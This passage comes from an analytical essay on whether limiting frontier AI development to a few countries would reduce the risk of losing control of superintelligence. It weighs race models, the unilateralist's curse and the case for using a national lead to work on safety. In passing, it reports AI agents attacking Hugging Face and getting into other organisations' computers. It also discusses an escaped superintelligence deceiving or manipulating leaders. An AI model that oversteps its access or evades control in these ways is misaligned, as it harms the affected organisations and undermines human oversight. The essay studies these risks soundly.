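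In their non-binding statement, the leaders ask for better information and some say in decisions, and insist that the gap in access to AI's benefits must not widen. They do not ask the builders to slow down or stop. These are modest requests if step 2 is right. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, welcomed the leaders' concern but wanted much more. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged every country to shut companies out of its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. A non-builder can do this without anyone's permission, but it would lose access to those companies' products.

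Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, said that "quite a number of states are now quite concerned" (The Journal, *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*). The Security Council discussed the subject on 23 September. A European diplomat told Reuters beforehand that the main aim was to draw attention to how a loss of control could threaten individual states' security (The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*). At the meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described a threat that crosses borders and that no single state can contain, according to a paraphrase by the Iranian agency Mehr News.

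The United States and China, the two leading builders, responded differently, but neither offered the other countries a veto over what it builds. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should develop their own expertise and share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

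### Slow progress and spillovers

Non-builders might be safer than this suggests if superintelligence arrives slowly. Rendall and colleagues accept that it could, and that this would give states and societies time to adapt. A government could disconnect critical systems from the internet, inspect its data centres for unaccounted-for programs, and train people to run the power grid by hand. Kwon made a similar but more modest suggestion, that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites.

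For this to work, warnings must arrive early enough for governments to act. Twelve weeks may be tolerable if systems improve over decades, but not if they improve greatly within months. The defences must also keep working as the attacker gets smarter, and a slow approach to superintelligence doesn't guarantee that. The larger benefit of a slow approach for non-builders may be indirect, since it would give the builders more time to find out whether their systems were misaligned.

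Countries that build no frontier AI may also benefit from it before anything goes wrong. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, points out that the makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small share of the value they create. AI companies that sell similar products may also drive down one another's prices. Most of the things that make AI useful, such as factories and skilled workers, are outside the United States. If this is right, much of the economic benefit of AI will go to countries that don't build it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes a similar hope among middle powers, that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it.

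All this assumes that the builders keep selling, and the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly a government can cut foreigners off. Even if they keep selling, the gains compensate for the risk without reducing it. Forethought also wants middle powers to use their economic and military leverage to ensure that a superintelligence would refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. This could be valuable protection against domination, but it works only if developers can build in such a refusal and make it last. It therefore offers little protection against a misaligned superintelligence.

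### Fearon's doubts

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would overturn the balance of power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with a well-protected nuclear arsenal would remain extremely hard to conquer. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far stronger countries.

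A state with superintelligence could cancel that protection only by destroying all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or blocking nearly every retaliatory strike. Destroying the weapons would mean finding and hitting every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse realistically. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon thinks blocking retaliation would be harder still, because even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. He concludes that getting to AGI first would not bring the leap in military power that people fear, and that the fear doesn't justify an arms race.

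This is limited reassurance for most middle powers. None of the 20 countries whose leaders first signed the UN statement has nuclear weapons of its own, and Fearon accepts that AGI could make conventional forces more effective against a non-nuclear opponent. Some signatories are American allies, but their safety then depends on the United States, as in the Vassal's Wager.

Fearon's argument is also about states, and he says he has no "considered views" on AI systems that act with their own agency. Nuclear deterrence works because a state's leaders don't want to lose their cities. A misaligned superintelligence would have none, and although it might care about its data centres, these could be spread across many countries, including the one making the threat.

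Some of his reasoning carries over. An escaped superintelligence could not predict a coin toss without information it had no way to get, and it would still need factories and working supply chains to build a weapon, however brilliant the design. While it depended on people for these, they might have time to notice and resist. So a country that builds no frontier AI has better prospects if physical obstacles slow a superintelligence down than if the system can get around them by persuading or deceiving people. Fearon admits he is not sure what anyone could do about an AI able to brainwash or extort a country's leaders.

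He objects to assuming that AGI could have any power physics allows, because no policy could then protect anyone. On that assumption, he writes, the only rational course would be to try to destroy all work on the technology, everywhere and at once. Racing for such powers would make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

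## Do fewer building countries mean a lower chance of catastrophe?

If a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, the world has a reason to want fewer attempts to build one, because each attempt carries some risk. This is the best case for restriction, and it is compatible with steps 1 and 2 of the argument. It doesn't depend on the permitted countries being wiser or more careful than the excluded ones.

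### Counting the builders

Suppose that n builders each make a superintelligence, and that each loses control of it with probability p, whatever happens to the others. All of them keep control with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is 5 per cent, going from ten builders to one cuts the risk from about 40 per cent to 5 per cent, a reduction of seven-eighths. When p is 90 per cent, the same change cuts the risk from almost certain to 90 per cent. The strong conclusion, that restriction leaves the risk unchanged, is false in both cases. The weak conclusion, that it leaves the risk too high, is hard to deny when p is 90 per cent, but people could reasonably disagree about it when p is 5 per cent.

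However, the risk in the formula depends on the number of builders, and restricting AI to one country could still leave several. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists the US companies Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among those that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. If a restriction left five builders out of ten, each with a 5 per cent chance of failure, the total risk would fall from 40 per cent to 23 per cent. To reduce it to 5 per cent, the permitted country would also have to merge its developers or close all but one, and export controls would not make it do either.

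### The most optimistic builder decides

The number of potential builders also matters before anyone builds anything, because one of them must first judge that building is safe enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, which cools the climate for everyone.

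They call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if every country wants what is best for the world and none is biased towards action. Their estimates may be right on average, but the highest estimate decides what happens. The more countries there are, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

In their mathematical model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent estimates V with a random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the chance of a mistaken decision instead of a failed system.

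If building a superintelligence would be a mistake at present, this is a second reason to want few countries to be able to build one. But the benefit depends on which country remains. If nine of the ten are excluded at random, the chance of a mistaken decision falls from 82 per cent to 16. If the permitted country is the most optimistic of the ten, excluding the others does not lower the chance, because that country would go ahead whenever any of the others would.

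The countries able to build advanced AI may well be the ones most optimistic about it, since a country doesn't usually reach the frontier of a technology that it thinks nobody should develop. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about voting. If some agents never acquired the means to undertake a project because they judged it harmful long ago, a vote among those who can undertake it may favour the optimists.

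"The Unilateralist's Curse" discusses several remedies, including majority votes and deference to existing laws. National laws are not enough for a global problem, because the country that thinks best of the project is the one most likely to allow it. The paper also considers a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest agent may decide. Height is unrelated to optimism, so this rule removes the bias towards action, although the tallest agent may still be wrong. Restricting AI to some countries works like this rule, except that the permitted countries would probably be chosen for their lead in AI.

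*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as afflicting all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that rational agents can correct for it by demanding more favourable evidence when others could also act. In one version of their model, two agents should each act only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54, and four agents only if it exceeds 1. A government following this advice would ask why every other government had looked at the same project and declined, but a government that is also competing for money or power has a reason not to ask.

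Another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, relies on the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The historical record is also a poor guide to superintelligence. The rabbits that Thomas Austin released in Australia in 1859 destroyed huge areas of farmland, but people survived to deal with them, and they might not survive a misaligned superintelligence.

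### When failures share a cause

The calculation with ten builders assumed that one builder's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. This is doubtful, because frontier developers train their systems in much the same way. If that method produces misaligned superintelligences, it will do so for all of them.

In the extreme case, either every builder fails or none does. If each builder has a 5 per cent risk of failure, the total risk is then also 5 per cent, whether there are ten builders or one, so restriction does not reduce it. This is one of the few assumptions that would establish the strong conclusion. It also makes an unrestricted world much safer than in the first calculation, because the total risk with ten builders is 5 per cent instead of 40.

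The risk is probably partly shared among builders and partly separate for each. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the common method is fatally flawed and, if it isn't, each builder has about a 1 per cent chance of failing through its own mistake, such as a badly designed reward or a rushed test. Each builder's total risk is again 5 per cent. With ten builders, the chance of at least one failure is about 14 per cent, so a restriction that left only one builder would cut the risk to 5 per cent.

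A person's view of restriction should depend partly on why they expect failure. If they worry mostly about carelessness, they have good reason to want fewer builders, because each new one makes its own mistakes. They have much less reason if they think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, because the last remaining builder would not know either.

### When the first superintelligence settles the outcome

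The calculation also holds only if every builder goes on to build a superintelligence. If the first one is misaligned and takes over the world, nobody else will get to build one. If it is aligned, its owner might use it to stop everyone else from building one, or to protect the world from anything they built. In either case the risk depends only on the first system, so if each builder has a 5 per cent chance of building a misaligned one, the total risk is 5 per cent however many compete.

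A catastrophe would probably end the race, but it is less certain that a success would. The winner would have to be willing to use its superintelligence against its rivals' projects, which is close to the domination that other countries fear. If it left them alone, they might keep building, and each new superintelligence would bring another risk of failure. Several builders might also succeed within weeks of one another, before any of them could stop the rest.

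If the first superintelligence does settle the outcome, a restriction can still help by making its builder more careful. A developer that expects to be overtaken next month may skip tests it would otherwise run. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this pressure, and in most of them more competitors make it worse.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

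The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 5, a team that abandons all precautions adds only 1 to a score that ability can change by as much as 5. When µ is 0.1, a very weak team can beat a strong one by taking slightly fewer precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

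Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each such win is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

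s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if µ is at least en. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is large enough. It rises with n because a team pays for its own carelessness only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often.

Armstrong and colleagues then calculate the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows the capabilities of all teams. Their formulas give the following risks when e is 0.5.

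| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When µ is 1, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk by 17 to 60 percentage points, depending on what the teams know. This is good evidence against the strong conclusion, at least within the model, because having fewer teams lowers the risk even though only the first AI counts.

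More teams make the race safer in one setting, when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then have a reason to take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With e at 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, where the risk is only about 5 per cent for either number. With e at 1, this happens when µ is about 7.3 and the risk is 2.5 per cent. The exception therefore does little to support the case against restriction, since it applies only when the race is already fairly safe.

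The model is very simple. All the teams draw their capabilities from the same range, whereas a real restriction would leave the strongest teams in the race and try to remove weaker ones. Removing a team that had almost no chance of winning should make less difference than removing a team does in the model. The teams also choose their safety levels once and cannot watch each other and respond.

That last assumption affects one of the paper's more surprising results, that races are safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what that knowledge can handle. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough they can restrain each other, because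 each knows the other will respond if it speeds ahead. Hidden progress makes this harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

In this model, a firm that is behind adds nothing to the risk until it overtakes the leader. Excluding it would therefore help only by removing the chance that it catches up or by reducing the pressure on the leader to hurry.

### Two rivals or one

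In other recent models, more competitors also increase the danger, but the benefit of removing one depends on how many remain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed.

Firms in this model may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an interview published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". If staying out gives no protection (step 2 of the argument), fear of a catastrophe is a weak reason to stay out.

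Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that limiting firms' resources can increase the risk. When few firms are racing, giving each more resources can lower the risk because they spend some of the extra on safety, but when many are racing, it raises the risk. This matters for chip controls, which limit some builders' resources but may not remove those builders from the race. Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which resembles a licensing scheme more than a general shortage of chips.

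Gan tries to measure the effect of each extra competitor by modelling AI laboratories during a period of rapid progress, from systems that can automate programming to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. To isolate the effect of competition, he assumes that when all laboratories do research at the same given rate, the total risk is the same however many there are.

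| Laboratories | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The laboratories hurry because each expects a better chance of winning a commercial prize if it arrives early, and because each considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds for everyone.

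Gan takes the 75 per cent risk for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that these laboratories spend half their computing on capability research. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and comparing the rows is more informative. Going from five laboratories to four makes no difference, because both races run at the maximum speed the model allows. Going from three to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points but still leaves it at 53 per cent.

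Three laboratories bound by a common limit on research would run a risk of only about 6 per cent. A single laboratory would run the same risk under Gan's formula, because it has nobody to race and takes the whole danger into account. Most of the benefit of having fewer builders therefore comes from removing the last rival, or from an agreement that stops the rivals racing. A restriction that leaves two fierce competitors in one country would bring only a small part of that benefit.

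Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately. None could get ahead, so in his model they would slow down as much as under the common limit. Immediate publication is nearly the opposite of a restriction, which tries to keep discoveries from some countries. But Gan leaves out the effect of publication on foreign rivals, and real laboratories could publish late or keep their best work private.

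### What a bigger lead does

Restriction may leave an excluded country in the race, only further behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, offers a way to think about this. It argues that halting the development of superintelligence can serve each superpower's own interests. One of the authors is Anthony Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for such a halt.

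In this model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Both get −C if the winner loses control of its AI, where C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe victory. The winner loses control 15 per cent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one of these surveys, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

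If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, Δ is the size of the lead and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence. A country that races while its rival pauses gains an advantage equal to a lead of 0.15.

The important question for each country is how costly a catastrophe must be before it prefers to pause, given that its rival is pausing. Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85, and let q be the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The country should pause once C exceeds

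W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1.

If W is 1, so that the winner takes everything, and σ is 0.1, the threshold simplifies to about 5.18q − 1. When the countries are level, q is 0.5, so each pauses once C exceeds about 1.6. Racing would raise a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, but when C is 1.6, the danger from racing cancels this gain almost exactly.

If one country has a lead of 0.2, it wins 88 per cent of the time when both pause, so q is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the laggard. The leader's threshold is about −0.4, so it pauses regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be. Racing would raise its chance of winning only to 97 per cent. The laggard's threshold is about 3.6. Racing would more than triple its chance of winning, from 12 per cent to 38, so it would pause only to avoid a much worse catastrophe.

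A similar formula applies when the rival is already racing. Level countries then pause only if C exceeds about 8.9. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses if C exceeds about 1.35, and the laggard only if it exceeds about 16.4. Together, these thresholds produce four possible "worlds":

- In **Preemption**, both countries race.
- In **Trust**, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race.
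- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- In **Safe Harmony**, both pause.

The following table shows how a lead changes the outcome and the chance of a catastrophe.

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Countries level | One country leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption: 15% | Preemption: 15% |
| 2.5 | Trust: 0% or 15% | Subversion: 5.7% |
| 5 | Trust: 0% or 15% | Safe Harmony: 0% |
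| 10 | Safe Harmony: 0% | Safe Harmony: 0% |

Using restrictions to widen a lead can therefore lower or raise the risk. When C is 5, a wider lead lowers it, because evenly matched countries might race out of mistrust and the lead removes that possibility. When C is 2.5, the effect depends on what the countries would have done otherwise. If they would have raced, the lead cuts the risk from 15 per cent to 5.7 per cent. If both would have paused, the lead gives the trailing country a reason not to pause, and the risk rises from zero.

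In the model, a very large lead lowers the risk further. With a lead of 0.5, a racing laggard wins only about 3 per cent of the time, so the chance of a catastrophe is below half a per cent even if the laggard never pauses. A supporter of chip controls could fairly cite this result, but nobody knows how many months of progress a lead of 0.2 or 0.5 represents, so we can't tell from the model whether any real restriction would produce a large enough lead.

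The low risk also depends on the generous assumption that a country can pause, still win the race, and then build a superintelligence with no chance of losing control of it. If alignment is too hard for even a careful builder, a leader that pauses and wins may still cause a catastrophe, and a bigger lead would not prevent it.

The thresholds also depend on the assumption that racing carries a 15 per cent risk. If the risk were only 5 per cent, and racing gave a correspondingly smaller advantage, level countries would pause only once C exceeded about 2.9. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard's threshold would be about 5.9. Governments would also act on their beliefs about the risk and cost, which could be far from the truth. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence can't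 show whether a government that was behind would value C at 2.5 or at 5, a difference that determines whether it races in the model.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind encourages risk-taking. This supports the model's account of the laggard, but an idealised experiment is only modest evidence about how governments would behave.

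Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model has only two players. They expect additional countries to make a stable pause less likely, as the results of Armstrong and colleagues suggest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models the race with only two players, and notes that companies and smaller states may take part. A country behind both superpowers might race even if those two were willing to pause.

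The countries in Roussel's model also choose only once. In reality, a government could pause for a year, see what its rival did and then change its mind. That might make a pause easier to start, because a government could resume work if its rival cheated. It might also make the pause harder to keep, because each government would have many chances to cheat.

Finally, Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends as soon as one country builds a superintelligence, though they accept that the loser might carry on and build its own. If both countries eventually built one, each with an independent 15 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 28 per cent.

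## Would the permitted countries use their lead to be careful?

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country with a big enough lead pauses because racing would hardly improve its chance of winning. Many supporters of restriction hope the United States will do the same. They want it far enough ahead of China that, when AI becomes dangerous, American developers can stop and make their systems safe before anyone overtakes them.

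### The argument from the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on how superintelligence might arrive. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the United States could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Suppose American developers could build a superintelligence in January and Chinese developers could build one in September. The Americans could spend up to eight months on extra safety work and still finish first. If both could finish in January, any delay by one side would let the other finish first.

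Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work. They say he seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place.

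### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has wanted democracies to lead in AI since at least 2024, but his reasons have changed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries gave up competing. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies in a position like the one they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, quotes the passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The passage is about domination and does not mention using the lead to work on safety.

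A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched the performance of American models at a lower cost. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that this made chip controls even more important. Anthropic has similarly argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The Decoder describes the plan in Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to isolate itself from autocracies.

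By September Amodei wanted developers to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from models that weak. He argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

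Amodei still wants to keep China behind. In the essay, he asks the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also calls for action against unauthorised distillation and for a lead "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). He would welcome an agreement with China, but NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports his warning that authoritarian governments might secretly break one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

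A lead makes a catastrophic loss of control less likely only if three things are true:

- The lead lasts longer than the necessary safety work.
- The leading developer recognises that it must stop, and is willing to do so.
- Rivals in the developer's own country do not use up the time.

### How long the lead is

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch compares public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months, for a total lead of about nine. In November, Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

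A nine-month lead is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, China would finish the year three months ahead. After a two-year stop, it would be fifteen months ahead.

ChinaTalk argues that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing or the use of AI to do AI research. Holding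 finished models back for longer before release might not reduce the lead at all.

However, delaying release offers little protection against loss of control. Developers would keep building more capable systems in the meantime, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. An unreleased system can still get into other organisations' computers, as the Medicare breach showed.

Limits on computing do delay AI development, and the Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. If a 16-fold advantage in computing gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Halving American computing would therefore set American developers back about three months, and it would shorten their lead by the same amount unless Chinese developers slowed down too. To delay American progress by a year, the United States would have to give up more than 90 per cent of its computing, leaving it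 with only slightly more than China has.

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). At that speed, a nine-month lead puts a developer much further ahead in capability, but the developer still has only nine months to understand its own system. AI could also speed up safety research, but only if researchers can trust the systems that help them.

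Nobody knows how much time is enough. Amodei hopes for a year or two, while Tegmark is willing to wait a couple of decades for AGI that people can control. Even a short delay could help a little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a superintelligence built now would have a 20 per cent chance of escaping control, and that safety work halves this chance every year. Eight months of work would then reduce it to about 13 per cent. If halving it took ten years, eight months would reduce it only to about 19 per cent.

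### What caution costs

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks some opponents of AI regulation greatly overstate how much safety rules would help China catch up with the United States. He considers rules that would make companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. He estimates that they would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of rules might add another 1 per cent.

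Alexander estimates that the American advantage in computing is about tenfold, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years. A 2 per cent cost would reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of computing is worth the same amount of time, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

Export controls have a much larger effect. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress's projections for 2026, in which the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large-scale sales of advanced chips to China could reduce the ratio to about two, which by Alexander's conversion gives a lead of only four to seven months. This makes it hard to defend chip sales while opposing safety rules on the grounds that the rules help China.

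Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* agrees with many of these points but argues that Alexander underestimates the cost of compliance. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in its legal department, but the lawyers slow the whole business by much more than that. If safety rules cost ten times as much as Alexander thinks, the advantage would fall from tenfold to about eightfold, and the lead would shrink by five to ten weeks. This could matter in a close race, especially if recursive self-improvement makes each week important.

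Even so, five to ten weeks would leave most of Alexander's one or two years intact. The bigger limitation of his argument is that these rules don't require anyone to stop. He shows that the United States can take ordinary precautions without losing its lead, but the argument from the lead is about a developer that discovers a serious problem and has to give up months of progress to fix it.

### Whether the leader would stop in time

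The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence so far that developers will sometimes stop. In August OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and promised not to resume until it was confident in new safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

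The companies gave something up by pausing, and these pauses show that a developer can stop without an order from its government. But the companies paused after AI agents had already got into other organisations' systems. A developer that waits for an accident before it stops is relying on the first serious accident being recoverable.

Anthropic's next delay is better evidence of foresight. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved staff to security work, fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, and paused the general release of new frontier models. In June, when Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa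 told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The training delay makes his view harder to defend, although six weeks is a small fraction of a year or two.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Anthropic's rule would then add at most 84 days. Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei says he needs. The real delay would be shorter under either rule, because researchers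 could continue with older models while they waited.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its old safety pledge with a policy under which it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead makes caution easier. But if two developers with this policy were level, neither would have promised to pause.

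A developer that is willing to stop must still recognise the danger. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but a developer could wrongly believe that its system is safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If they can't, a developer could follow its own rules perfectly, see no reason to stop, and still lose control.

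The permitted country's government also has to be willing to slow down, since it can encourage developers to pause or press them to keep going. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner took the United States' interest in safety for granted. They quote President Trump's claim in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and say that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, although NDTV points out that they agree about keeping China from catching up. A president who thinks winning is what matters has much more reason to seek a lead than to use it to be careful.

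On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says the accord encourages the industry to adopt steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, independent experts with the same access as employees. Such evaluators could help a company notice a problem that its managers had missed or ignored. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that finds a problem can legally carry on.

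The administration has not protected the lead consistently either. Trump has kept export controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip. NDTV also reports that his administration has not taken tougher measures against chip smuggling in South-East Asia, and that it fears China might respond to new restrictions by withholding rare earths, which American weapons manufacturers need.

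### Rivals in the same country

Even if a government is cautious and has a long lead over China, its own companies could use up that lead. The country's lead is that of its most advanced developer, which may be only weeks ahead of the next one in the same country. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for that reason. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

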